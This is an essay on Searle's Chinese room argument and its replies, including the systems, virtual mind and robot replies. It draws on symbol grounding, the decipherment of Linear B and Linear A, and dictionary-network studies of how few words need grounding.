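Many of Searle's critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say it doesn't follow that nothing there does. He can answer questions only by using a rulebook, piles of Chinese writing, pencils and scratch paper. According to the *systems reply*, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the whole collection understands Chinese and the man is only one part of it. The philosopher Georges Rey, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the reply's supporters, compares the man to a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions one after another and isn't expected to know what a story is about.

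Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and all the Chinese writing, and does every calculation in his head. The man can then work outdoors, and no part of the system lies outside him. Searle argued that the man still understands no Chinese, so the system doesn't either, because it is now just a part of him.

We can fairly suppose that the man memorises the rulebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe a man called Otto, who has a failing memory and writes everything he needs in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. If they are right, it should make little difference whether the rulebook is on a shelf or in the man's head.

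The memoriser now goes to a restaurant in Beijing, where the waiter holds up a card that reads 你想吃汉堡吗 ("Do you want to eat a hamburger?"). He works through the rules and writes 想吃 ("I do"). He may not be hungry, and he is surprised when a hamburger arrives a few minutes later, because he didn't know what his answer meant.

Some defenders of the systems reply accept this and say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thought the two were not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason he could see to credit the Chinese one with understanding was that it gave the right answers, and whether right answers are enough was the point in dispute. He added that if a suitable input, output and program were enough,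 his stomach would understand too, because at some level of description it also processes information.

The comparison with the stomach is weak, because nobody could use a stomach to find out whether a customer ate his hamburger unless someone who already knew the answer decided how to read the digestive juices. The complaint about begging the question is better, but it also applies to Searle, who assumes that a system that works by shape can know only shapes, just as his opponents assume that correct answers show understanding.

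### Whether he contains something that understands

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Jack Copeland argues that Searle's reasoning goes wrong in a different way in each version of the story. He takes no position on whether the system understands.

Searle reasons from part to whole when he argues that the system doesn't understand because the man in the room doesn't. Copeland compares this with arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company that employs him hasn't either. Anatoly Mickevich's Russian-language story "The Game", published under a pseudonym in 1961, has a similar example. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, each doing small calculations on binary numbers received from a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though no student translated it alone.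 Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, but the story shows only that no student was thinking about the sentence.

Once the man has memorised the rules, Searle reasons in the opposite direction, from the whole man to a part of him. This requires the further premise that if a person can't do something, no part of him can. Such a premise holds for some properties, such as weight, since if a suitcase weighs less than twenty kilos, so does everything inside it. It fails for others, such as size, since a man can't fit into a matchbox but his tooth can.

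Copeland argues that a part of a person can have a mental ability that the person lacks. In his thought experiment, researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his brain, which they connect to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man watches the proofs appear and can't understand them, although a part of him produced them. In a more familiar example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland suggests that parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the difficult equations that enable him to catch a ball, whether or not he could solve them on paper.

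Searle could answer that a program can prove theorems and solve equations without understanding, so neither example contains a part that understands. Copeland points out that Searle was quite willing to say that his brain understands English. But in that case Searle understands English too. He needs a reason to think that a part of someone can understand a language only if the person does, and he never gave one. The restaurant example shows that the man doesn't know what he ordered, but not whether a part of him understands the language.

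A short 2004 paper, *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, goes further and claims that the memoriser himself may understand. It argues that once he has the program in his head, he speaks Chinese, so Searle needs an independent reason to deny that he understands it. One such reason is that a Chinese speaker who writes 想吃 ("want to eat") about a hamburger expects food, while the memoriser doesn't.

### A second mind in the same head

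John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the man Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese. McCarthy thought Jekyll might, provided the process met the other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel the two take turns with one body, but here Hyde carries out the program that specifies Jekyll.

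Philosophers call this the *virtual mind reply*. According to the systems reply, the man together with his books understands, whereas according to the virtual mind reply, a new mind created by running the program does. This is similar to how a console creates characters when it runs a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and the console is neither of them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, suggested a similar idea in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher.

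The philosopher David Cole worked it out in most detail, in papers from 1991 and 1994. He first points out that Searle says little about the conversations. Schank's programs answered a few questions about a customer, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions about itself. Suppose the man has memorised two rulebooks, one for Chinese and one for Korean, and people ask him the same questions in English, Chinese and Korean.

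| Question | In English | In Chinese | In Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do you live? | Berkeley | Chengdu | Busan |
| What did you have for breakfast? | Toast | Rice porridge | Seaweed soup |
| Do you know Chinese? | No | Yes | No |
| Do you know Korean? | No | No | Yes |

Only the English answers are the man's own. His memories and opinions make no difference to the Chinese and Korean answers, to which he contributes only his industriousness. Cole then argues that one mind cannot both know Korean and not know it. If the Chinese and Korean answers come from minds, they come from two different minds, and neither is the man's. Neither mind can be the whole system, because the one system produces both sets of answers. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical things that run them.

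This affects the first premise of Searle's narrow argument, which says that if strong AI is true, the right program gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it. Cole proposes instead that running the right program creates understanding, without specifying who has it. This version is just as bold as the original, but the man's report that he understands no Chinese is not evidence against it.

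However, the incompatible answers in Cole's argument show that the answerers are different minds only if they are minds at all. A novelist can write lines for a man from Chengdu and a woman from Busan without creating two real people. Cole could reply that the novelist uses her own understanding of both characters, while the memoriser uses none of his, so the knowledge in the answers must belong to somebody else. Searle would have said that it belonged to the programmers. That was a good answer for Schank's scripts, which people wrote by hand, but it is less satisfying for a language model, which may correctly describe a dish that its developers have never heard of.

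### Carrying out a mind and having one

Haugeland objected that Searle was imagining the wrong thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Searle asks what it would be like to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the steps that are supposed to produce *another* mind, so he would naturally notice only the steps. Block likewise denies that a man who memorises the system becomes the system. He thinks the result would resemble multiple personality, with two persons in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese.

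Haugeland had made the same point in 1980 with a better example. In it, a Chinese woman's neurons acquire a thin coating that stops them from setting each other off. A tiny demon, who knows only English, stimulates each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have done so. Haugeland thought she would still understand Chinese, although the demon would not understand any Chinese.

Searle accepted that she would understand. He said that her neurons still had the right causal powers and only needed help, just as someone who has to be massaged awake in the morning is still capable of consciousness. But in accepting this, he conceded that an agent can carry out essential steps of someone's understanding without sharing any of it. The memoriser's ignorance therefore doesn't by itself prove anything about Jekyll, any more than the demon's does about the woman, so Searle's case has to rest on the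 difference between neurons and a program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's failing neurons, one after another, with artificial ones that Searle operates by radio from his room, following a rulebook. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, and she goes on talking normally. If she ends up understanding nothing, she must have lost her understanding, suddenly or gradually, without any sign of it in what she said. Searle regarded it as an empirical question whether another material could do what neurons do, so he need not have expected her to lose anything. He denied only that having the right program would guarantee that she still understood.

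### Looking for the second mind

Stevan Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) gives the most careful defence of Searle on this point. Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's original article, and at first expected to refute it. Normally nobody can observe directly whether another mind understands. But if understanding depends only on the program and not on what runs it, Harnad argues, anyone can run the program and check whether they understand. He calls this "Searle's Periscope". If even one thing that runs the program doesn't understand, then the program alone is not enough for understanding.

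Harnad considers the second mind a desperate invention, and remarks that such speculation could save even creationism. He is more interested in the suggestion that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. A person who can't recall a telephone number may still be able to dial it, and people will say that in some sense she knew it. But exchanging letters with a pen pal for a lifetime without any idea of what they say would be more like sleepwalking, and he thinks nobody means this by understanding a language.

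The man can use the periscope to inspect only his own mind, though, so if the program creates understanding in a second mind, he won't notice it. Harnad grants that the argument is not a proof and says only that it gives the most plausible prediction from what people know, which seems fair. Nobody has independent evidence of a mind that came about in this way, but the man's failure to notice one is not evidence against it.

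Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, relies on a different kind of implausibility. He imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with the population doing the processing, and cannot believe that understanding could be present without entering the consciousness of anyone carrying out the steps. Cole had a reply as early as 1984. He imagined that each neuron in his brain was conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would also find it incredible that squirting chemicals at each other amounted to somebody's understanding English, but they would be wrong, since Cole understands English.

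Christian Kaernbach, a psychologist, tried in 2005 to look for the second mind in a laboratory. He used arithmetic in a finite field, which is a number system with a fixed, small set of numbers. The simplest kind works like a clock. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, three hours after 4 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Kaernbach presented the rules with letters in place of the numbers, first as a table that participants could consult, and then had them learn it by heart. A table for adding on the five-hour clock might look like this:

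| | K | L | M | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K** | N | K | P | M | L |
| **L** | K | L | M | N | P |
| **M** | P | M | K | L | N |
| **N** | M | N | L | P | K |
| **P** | L | P | N | K | M |

Someone who has memorised the rulebook can answer P to "K and M" without knowing that K is 3, M is 4 and P is 2.

Kaernbach's participants mastered the rules without reporting that they had anything to do with numbers. He then looked for knowledge they could not report by comparing their reaction times with those of a control group who knew what the letters stood for. If the participants were unknowingly doing arithmetic, they might be slow and quick on the same problems as the control group. The two patterns matched quite closely, but Kaernbach traced the match to how much the participants had to hold in memory and to the way one response can speed up the next. He found no trace of hidden knowledge.

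This is good evidence for Searle's premise that people can master a procedure completely without learning what it is about. It does little to rule out virtual minds, because strong AI concerns programs that can hold a conversation, and no defender of virtual minds thinks that so small a set of rules would create a mind.

### Adding, playing chess and understanding

Robert Abelson, a Yale psychologist who worked with Schank, thought that Searle expected too much of understanding. In his 1980 commentary on Searle's article, he asked what a child learning to add does besides apply rules. Abelson argued that she is still learning rules when she sees that sums work for any objects she puts together, or that the columns of a sum correspond to pennies, dimes and dollars, though someone might say that she now understands. The second of these rules connects one set of rules with another. As a child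 acquires more rules and they link up, people begin to say that she understands. He added that since most people understand arithmetic imperfectly, they should give a computer the benefit of the doubt if it does as well as they do. Searle replied that modesty about human understanding is no reason to think that running a program produces understanding.

In a task like Kaernbach's, linked rules can narrow down what the symbols stand for. The addition table above has more than one correct reading. K, M, N and P could be 3, 4, 1 and 2, or they could be 1, 3, 2 and 4. A multiplication table would decide between these readings, because K times M is P on the first and M on the second. So a second table leaves only one way to match the letters with numbers, whereas the second card did not settle whether the clerk's signs meant *and* or *or*. A learner with both tables could work out the match if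 she already knew some arithmetic and thought to look for it.

Abelson's rules about objects and coins are of a different kind. To follow the rule that three things and four things make seven things, a child has to pick out things, and she can't learn how from instructions that identify symbols by shape alone. Abelson may be right that understanding arithmetic consists entirely of following rules, but that wouldn't show that the man in the room has the right sort of rules, because all of his lead from one mark to another.

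Chess suits Abelson's view better. The operator of Turing's paper chess machine could write down moves such as N–QB7 without knowing chess, just as people could carry out his wartime codebreaking procedures without knowing what they were working on.

Suppose an operator learns the chess instructions by heart, and the instructions are good. She can now beat most people by exchanging slips of paper with them. She has never seen a chessboard, doesn't know that she is playing a game, and is not pleased when she wins. If a friend explains the notation to her one evening, she will be able to set up a board and follow what she has been doing, but her play won't get any better.

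Something in this story plays chess, though the operator doesn't know that chess exists. That supports the systems reply, at least for chess. A legal move on a slip of paper is a real move, so a procedure that always produces good moves has nearly all of the skill. Conversation is less self-contained. When the memoriser writes 想吃, he has fully followed the rulebook, but a person who writes it in a restaurant is also saying that she wants to eat something, and she expects food to come.

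### Seven million pages

Nobody could actually memorise such a rulebook. Its size depends on how the program works, but a book that listed a reply to every possible question would be too large to fit in the universe. With 3,000 common characters there are about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ strings of twenty characters, and although nearly all are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to list.

A program that calculates its replies can be much smaller. A language model with seven billion adjustable numbers is small by present standards. Those numbers would fill seven million pages if printed a thousand to a page. The model does roughly one multiplication per number to choose each character or piece of a word. A man who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 220 years to choose a single character, and more than four centuries to give the waiter in Beijing the two characters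 想吃.

Searle's argument requires only that the case be possible in principle. Mark Sprevak has questioned even this, arguing that not every system can run every program. Others think the man's slowness itself matters. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987 that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to make sense of its surroundings will not survive. On this view, a fast computer may have something that a man following the same rules lacks. Maudlin, who had already doubted that slower thinkers understand less, replied that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking, and that Searle's claim was about understanding, not quick thinking. Harnad calls it mere speculation that computation becomes thought at a certain speed.

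Maudlin is right that slowness doesn't rule out understanding. If a friend took a year to answer each letter but always answered sensibly, nobody would conclude that she couldn't read. Dennett's point is about getting along in the world, which the man in the room doesn't have to do.

The numbers are a bigger problem for Searle's confidence about what the memoriser would be like. He denied that he was relying on intuition. He said it was a plain fact that he didn't understand Chinese, and that it would be the same fact if somebody gave him rules for shuffling Chinese symbols. The first claim is beyond dispute, but the second is a prediction about a man with seven million pages of numbers in his head. That man would differ from Searle more than Searle differed from anyone who has ever lived. The prediction may be correct about what he would say of himself, but it is much harder to know what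 else might be going on in him.

### Whether he would pick up Chinese

The memoriser might also come to understand the symbols. Tim Crane, a British philosopher, argued in his 1995 book *The Mechanical Mind* that if Searle had learned the rules and also begun to act among Chinese people, he would soon have realised what the symbols meant. The second time the waiter holds up the card and a hamburger arrives, the man will start to suspect that the two are connected. Gwenda Moulton had reached this stage with the Japanese signal for a submarine.

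Searle agreed. When Dennett made a similar suggestion in 1980, Searle imagined a rule that required him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign. He said he would soon guess what the sign meant, and that this would be a step towards learning Chinese. But he would have taken that step by attaching a meaning to the symbol himself, because the rules did not include its meaning.

So Crane's point is true but gives little support to strong AI, as Crane himself saw. He concluded that meaning might begin to arise if the outside world affected the room, and that thinking therefore can't be only symbol manipulation. The rulebook plays hardly any part in this kind of learning, since a tourist who carried a few cards and had no idea how to answer them would learn the word for hamburger just as quickly.

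Çağatay (2019), in *A Fair Version of the Chinese Room*, first supposes that the man in the room gets pictures along with the Chinese. 苹果 ("apple") comes with pictures of apples in various colours, and 红色 ("red") with pictures of various red things. The man would soon understand the sentence 苹果是红色的, "The apple is red". But Çağatay admits that this version is unfair in the man's favour, because he already knew what apples were and only has to learn a new name for them, much as someone learning Morse code learns new signs for English letters. Çağatay therefore replaces him with an alien who has spent her life in a windowless starship and has never seen an apple or the Moon. He holds that she too could come to understand by recognising patterns, and that perception would make this quicker and deeper but isn't indispensable.

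Searle needs the premise that the man would understand nothing *however long* he stayed in the room, but he does not defend it. Çağatay is right to point this out, even if he is wrong about the alien. A person who spent years with Chinese texts would eventually stop seeing them as squiggles, because he would notice which signs appear together, as a reader can with Welsh sentences about fish. Searle can forbid the man to notice these patterns, since a computer would do only what its program required, but then the man's ignorance depends partly on the ban.

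Helen Keller's childhood is the nearest thing to a real case of someone using symbols without understanding them. An illness at nineteen months left her deaf and blind. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand, and Keller learned to spell several of them back before she knew that words existed. She later described this as imitation with her fingers. In April 1887 Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled W-A-T-E-R into the other, and Keller suddenly realised that the pattern was the name of the water running over her hand.

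In 2006, the American philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport compared Helen Keller with the man in the Chinese room. Before the pump she was in his position, producing correct signs that meant nothing to her. Rapaport argues that this changed when she connected two inner representations, one of the finger pattern and one of water. Because connecting one inner symbol with another is an operation on symbols, he concludes that manipulating symbols can be enough for understanding, provided that some of the symbols come from the senses.

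The comparison is most convincing for the weeks before the pump, when Keller could spell a word correctly without knowing that it was one. What happened at the pump can be read in two ways. If her inner representation was about water because water produced it, then connecting the spelled word to it worked only because the representation already had a meaning, and she was like the Morse learner, with sensations in place of English. If the representation was instead about water because of how it related to her other representations, then feeling the water only prompted her to make the connection, and a mind that had never touched water might in principle have made it in some other way.

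## Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone who has to learn Chinese only from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary can explain a word only with other words, whereas Anne Sullivan could explain W-A-T-E-R to Helen Keller by holding her hand under a pump.

Suppose she looks up 热 ("hot") and finds 温度高 ("of high temperature"). She can't read that either, so she looks up 温度 ("temperature") and finds 冷热的程度 ("degree of cold or heat"), which contains 热, the sign she started with. She tries 冷 ("cold") and finds 温度低 ("of low temperature"), which takes her back to 温度. Harnad compares this to a merry-go-round, because she keeps passing from one meaningless string to another.

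Harnad thinks that a person's chances of learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone depend on what she already knows. In his view, the task is difficult if she speaks English and is learning Chinese as a second language, and impossible if she has no language at all. He thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position as the learner with no language. The *symbol grounding problem* is his name for the question of how the meaning of symbols could rest on anything but more symbols. To *ground* a symbol is to connect it with the thing it stands for without relying on other symbols.

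The English speaker's task can't be hopeless, because people have done something very like it by deciphering ancient scripts and learning what the texts mean. Harnad attributes their success to already having a first language and knowing a good deal about the world. Gilman's Turkish message doesn't test this explanation, because he recovered the letters without learning what they meant.

### Linear B before anyone could read it

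Arthur Evans began digging at Knossos in Crete in 1900 and found thousands of clay tablets, many in a script he named Linear B. In *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1970), the classicist John Chadwick contrasts it with Old Persian and Etruscan. The scholar who deciphered Old Persian did not know the signs, but the language turned out to be close to one that scholars could read. Etruscan inscriptions use a form of the Greek alphabet, so people can sound them out, but no known language is close enough to explain the words. When Evans found Linear B, nobody knew the signs or the language.

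Even so, scholars could work out a lot. The scribes had divided their text into groups of two to eight signs, drawn from a set of about eighty-nine. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script like Chinese, so each sign probably stood for a syllable, as in Japanese kana. Other signs stood alone in front of numerals, and many were recognisable pictures of men, women, horses, pigs or chariots, so the tablets were evidently lists.

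Scholars could work out the meaning of some words from the lists. A word followed by the picture of a man and the numeral 1 was probably a man's name. A word that appeared on several tablets with the same picture and larger numbers was probably an occupation, such as cowherd. On lists of women, two words came before further numbers and had to mean "boys" and "girls", although the first scholars to say which was which got it wrong. A word at the bottom of a list, before a number equal to the sum of the numbers above, meant "total". Chadwick can imagine scholars understanding whole texts this way without knowing how any of the signs sounded.

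Most of this supports Harnad. The scholars recognised a horse's head because they had seen horses, and they knew that palaces keep accounts. The word for "total" is a partial exception, because the evidence for it is a relation among the numerals on the tablet, which a program that could add would find without any experience of horses or palaces.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, studied the grammar of the language written in Linear B in the 1940s. She showed that the word for "total" had one form for men and some animals and another for women and other animals, so the language had genders. She also found words that appeared in three related forms, and took the differences to be grammatical endings. In *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, Davis and Bronzo (2023) used her archive to reconstruct how she found these patterns, a process nobody had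 been able to describe exactly.

In a script of syllables, word endings contain information about sounds. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains this with the Italian for "good", *buono* or *buona*, which a Linear B scribe would have spelled bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The last signs differ, but both stand for syllables that begin with n. Someone who didn't know what sounds the signs stood for could still conclude that these two share a consonant. If other masculine words take the same ending as *buono*, their last signs probably share a vowel.

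Michael Ventris, a young English architect, took this much further. He counted where each sign occurred and found that a few of them mostly began words. These were probably plain vowels, because a vowel inside a word usually follows a consonant and shares its sign. Where a scribe had rubbed out one sign in a name and written another, Ventris inferred that the two sounded alike. He arranged the signs in a grid with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without knowing which consonants and vowels they were. This is part of his grid of February 1952, with the numbers that scholars use for the signs:

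| | Column I | Column II | Column V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row VII** | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| **Row VIII** | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| **Row IX** | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| **Row X** | | 70 | |

While building his grid of Linear B signs, Ventris thought the language was related to Etruscan. He was wrong, but this did little harm to the grid, because he based it on patterns in the tablets. A patient reader of a Chinese dictionary might likewise work out much of the grammar and still not know what any word meant.

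### Two Cretan towns and the Greek language

The grid had the same gap as the clerk's table for *and* and *or*. It showed that signs 30, 52 and 06 shared a consonant, but not which one, so someone could have read the whole row with n, s or k.

In June 1952 Ventris guessed the sounds of three signs. Sign 08 began so many words that it was probably *a*. Sign 06 and another sign, in column I, looked like the signs for *na* and *ti* in a script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. If they had the same sounds, row VIII had the consonant n, column I had the vowel i, and sign 30, which was in both, was *ni*.

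He also guessed that some of Kober's words were town names, and that their longer forms were like *Athenian* beside *Athens*. Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour near Knossos. In syllables this would be a-mi-ni-so, and only one word on the tablets fitted, 08-73-30-12. Sign 73 was already in the column for i, as *mi* should be. Sign 12 then had to be *so*, which gave column II the vowel o. Another common name, 70-52-12, was now something like ?o-no-so, and Ventris read it as ko-no-so, Knossos. The three guesses and the two town names gave him a sound for every sign in the table above.

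Counting could not have supplied this, because it required names of things that scholars knew from elsewhere. Place names are especially useful, since a town often keeps its name when the language around it changes. But they reveal little about the other words on a tablet, which scholars could interpret by recognising the language as Greek. The two forms of "total" were read as to-so and to-sa, close to the Greek for "so much". "Boys" and "girls" were read as ko-wo and ko-wa, which match early forms of Greek *kouros* and *korē* if the scribes left out consonants at the ends of syllables. Scholars had worked out the meanings of these words from the layout of the lists before anyone suspected Greek, so the agreement was good evidence that the language was Greek.

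Evans had come across similar evidence decades earlier. He read two signs beside the head of a maneless horse as *po-lo*, and he knew that *polos* is Greek for "foal". He rejected the reading because he was convinced that the tablets could not be in Greek. The most famous confirmation came in 1953 from a newly discovered tablet, on which the word *ti-ri-po-de*, "two tripods", stands beside a picture of a three-legged vessel and the numeral 2.

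Ventris's work therefore ended, like the Morse listener's, in a language that somebody could already read. But knowing Greek did not explain everything in the tablets. One from Pylos, on the Greek mainland, lists fourteen women as slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". Chadwick could translate it, but he could not say who the priestess was or what the gold was for, because the clerk wrote for readers who already knew. Judson, in *The (Ongoing) Decipherment of Linear B*, also counts nearly a sixth of the signs as still undeciphered.

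### Linear A, which people can pronounce

Linear B developed from an older Cretan script, Linear A, and kept about sixty of its syllable signs. Scholars give the shared signs their Linear B sounds, so they can read much of a Linear A tablet aloud, at least roughly. They also know that *ku-ro* appears before totals. But nobody knows the language, and they understand very little else. They are in nearly the same position as the US Navy's kana operators, except that they have no linguist who can translate the text.

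*Cracking the code* (Adkins, 2026) points out that every decipherment so far has needed an anchor, usually a text in two languages or a known related language, and that Linear A has neither. Machine learning has needed anchors too. According to *Rerouting Connection* (2025), a study of the undeciphered Indus script of ancient South Asia, machine learning has succeeded with Linear B and with Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language of Syria, both of which had known descendants.

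Guessing that two languages are related is risky. Around 1950 Ernst Sittig, a German scholar, assumed that the language of Linear B was related to a non-Greek language of Cyprus. He compared how often signs occurred in each, much as Gilman did with letters, and compared the signs' shapes. He considered his readings of fourteen signs certain, but only three were right.

Linear A also has too little text. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), the archaeologist Elizabeth Barber maintains that below a certain amount nobody can prove or disprove a decipherment. This threshold resembles Shannon's unicity distance. A text below it can receive conflicting translations. Chadwick quotes three for the Phaistos Disk, a clay disc from Crete with forty-five different signs. In one, a lord walks "on wings the breathless path", another is a Greek prayer to the goddess Rhea, and the third praises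 a supreme deity in a Semitic language.

New finds are helping decipherment only slowly. *Minoan Ivory Sceptre Covered with Two Linear A Inscriptions* (Choubineh, 2025) describes the longest known Linear A text, on an object from Knossos. At about 119 signs, it is not much longer than the message Gilman solved. Languagehat's *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* notes that the part on the object's ring has no numerals, so the sums that help with the accounts can't help there.

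Artificial intelligence had not changed this by the end of 2026. In June, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of the engineer Tom Di Mino, reported that he had read the script as an early Semitic language. Di Mino used AI to write programs that organised the texts, and started from a guess that one word in a set of prayers came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". Specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Cyrus Gordon had proposed a Semitic reading in 1957, but it never won wide acceptance.

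Woods and Jemelka, in *Deciphering Linear A, one checkable line at a time*, claim much less. They used AI tools on 1,721 inscriptions and report what survived checking, such as the structure of the accounts, sums that add up and possible names. They say the language remains undeciphered. Altuntaş (2026) reports in *3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk's Script* that in December Brent Davis gave trial sounds to all forty-five signs of the disc and found that the result could resemble Linear A. If he is right, he has linked the disc to other texts that nobody understands either, and he calls the work an experiment, not a decipherment.

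Linear A shows that Harnad's explanation is incomplete. Everyone who has worked on the script speaks at least one language and knows what sheep and olive oil are, yet no one has deciphered it. They mostly understand only the parts where a picture or a sum accompanies the words.

### The smallest set of words

The reader of a Chinese dictionary lacks even the pictures and sums. She could escape if somebody taught her a few of the words by pointing, and Harnad's group set out to calculate how few would be enough. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. They left out grammatical words such as *of* and *not*. The method is easiest to follow on a dictionary with seven entries:

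- *high*: not low
- *low*: not high
- *temperature*: how hot or cold
- *hot*: of high temperature
- *cold*: of low temperature
- *fever*: a high temperature
- *feverish*: with a fever

No definition uses *feverish*, so knowing it in advance would not help with any other entry, and we can remove it. After that, no remaining definition uses *fever*, so we can remove it too. Each of the five remaining words appears in the definition of another. The researchers call what is left the *kernel*.

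The learner doesn't need to know the whole kernel beforehand. *High* and *low* define each other, and so do *temperature* and *hot*, and *temperature* and *cold*. She must already know at least one word in each of these circles, because she can't learn the first one from the definitions. She can then always find another definition she understands, until she knows all the words. In this example, knowing *temperature* and either *high* or *low* is enough.

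In a real dictionary the circles are far too numerous to list, and no efficient general method is known for finding the smallest set that breaks them all. In 2009 the group could compute the kernel but not the smallest set. For the later paper they gave each word w a number x(w), which is 1 if the learner has to know the word in advance and 0 if she does not. A program then looked for the

smallest total of all x(w), such that the x(w) in every circle add up to at least 1.

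For *high* and *low* the condition is x(high) + x(low) ≥ 1. The researchers did not have to give the program every circle at the start, because they could add conditions as needed.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

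Several days of computing produced figures close to the smallest possible for the two larger dictionaries. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries meant to define everything with 2,000 basic words but did not quite manage it. In principle, a learner could start with fewer than 500, and many different sets of the same size would do. On average, people learn the kernel words younger and use them more often than the rest.

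Any finite dictionary that defines every word it uses must contain circles, but surprisingly few words are needed to break them. The numbers are approximate, because the researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order. They also left out grammatical words, which is more questionable. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says such words don't need grounding, but a learner who knows *high* can work out *low* only if she understands *not*.

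The calculation shows that definitions alone cannot teach her the starting words, but not that she has to learn them through her senses. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that people learn such words through the senses, although some researchers argue that text alone can ground words.

### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad proposed in 1990 how the senses might connect symbols to what they stand for. Sensing an object leaves an *icon*, a copy such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. A person can compare icons to judge whether two sights are alike, but she can't tell from them which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. For that she needs a *category detector*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever she might confuse with them. Evolution may have provided a few detectors, but people learn most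 by trying and being corrected. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn them too.

Names are added last. *Horse* is an arbitrary sign attached to the output of the horse detector, and *stripes* is attached to the output of another detector. *Zebra* can then mean "horse with stripes", and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise the first one she meets, because she has grounded *zebra* through the words that define it.

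Harnad doesn't claim that a detector understands anything. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a name is only a response until it can combine with others in statements. It is also unclear what the name stands for. If a child learns *horse* from horses and dogs and then applies it to a donkey, she may have made a mistake, or her word may have meant "horse or donkey" all along. Harnad holds that she learns to separate the two when she has to, and that any detector is provisional. That is a fair account of how her use of the word improves, but it doesn't settle what she meant before.

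### A camera for the Chinese room

Some of Searle's critics proposed a similar remedy for the Chinese room. According to the *robot reply*, a computer shut in a room can't know what 汉堡 means, but one inside a robot with cameras, wheels and arms might learn it as a child does, by seeing and handling hamburgers. Boden, Dennett, Fodor and Harnad have supported some version of this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

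Searle answered that sensors only deliver more symbols. He imagines a paper tape in the room, printed with digits that, unknown to him, come from the robot's camera. The rulebook now covers digits as well as Chinese. If the camera is pointing at a hamburger, he looks up a row of zeros and ones and writes 汉堡 without learning anything about hamburgers.

The trouble with this answer is that the man no longer does everything the robot does. He can memorise the rulebook, but the camera remains outside him, and if he used his own eyes instead, he would see the hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point with a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his instructions without knowing what is happening. Searle would not be guilty, because the actions are not his, and his ignorance may likewise be little evidence about whether the robot knows what it is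 doing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil adds that Searle's reasoning would also prove that brains understand nothing, since they work by moving chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

Fodor replied in 1980 that a computer could have beliefs about the world if the right causal connections linked it to the world, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head was not the right kind. In his view, Searle had shown that one connection fails and concluded that all of them would. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right. In 1981 Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, argued that such connections matter. He imagined a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it the illusion of a world. The brain might have thoughts that sound like English, but its word *vat* would not refer to vats, because its use of the word had no causal connection to them.

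By 1991 Fodor had changed his argument. He now held that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, so Searle, who reads the symbols and then acts, isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms. The condition seems too strict, because Haugeland's demon also stood between causes and effects, and even Searle accepted that the Chinese woman still understood Chinese. But that case also weakens Searle's answer to the robot reply.

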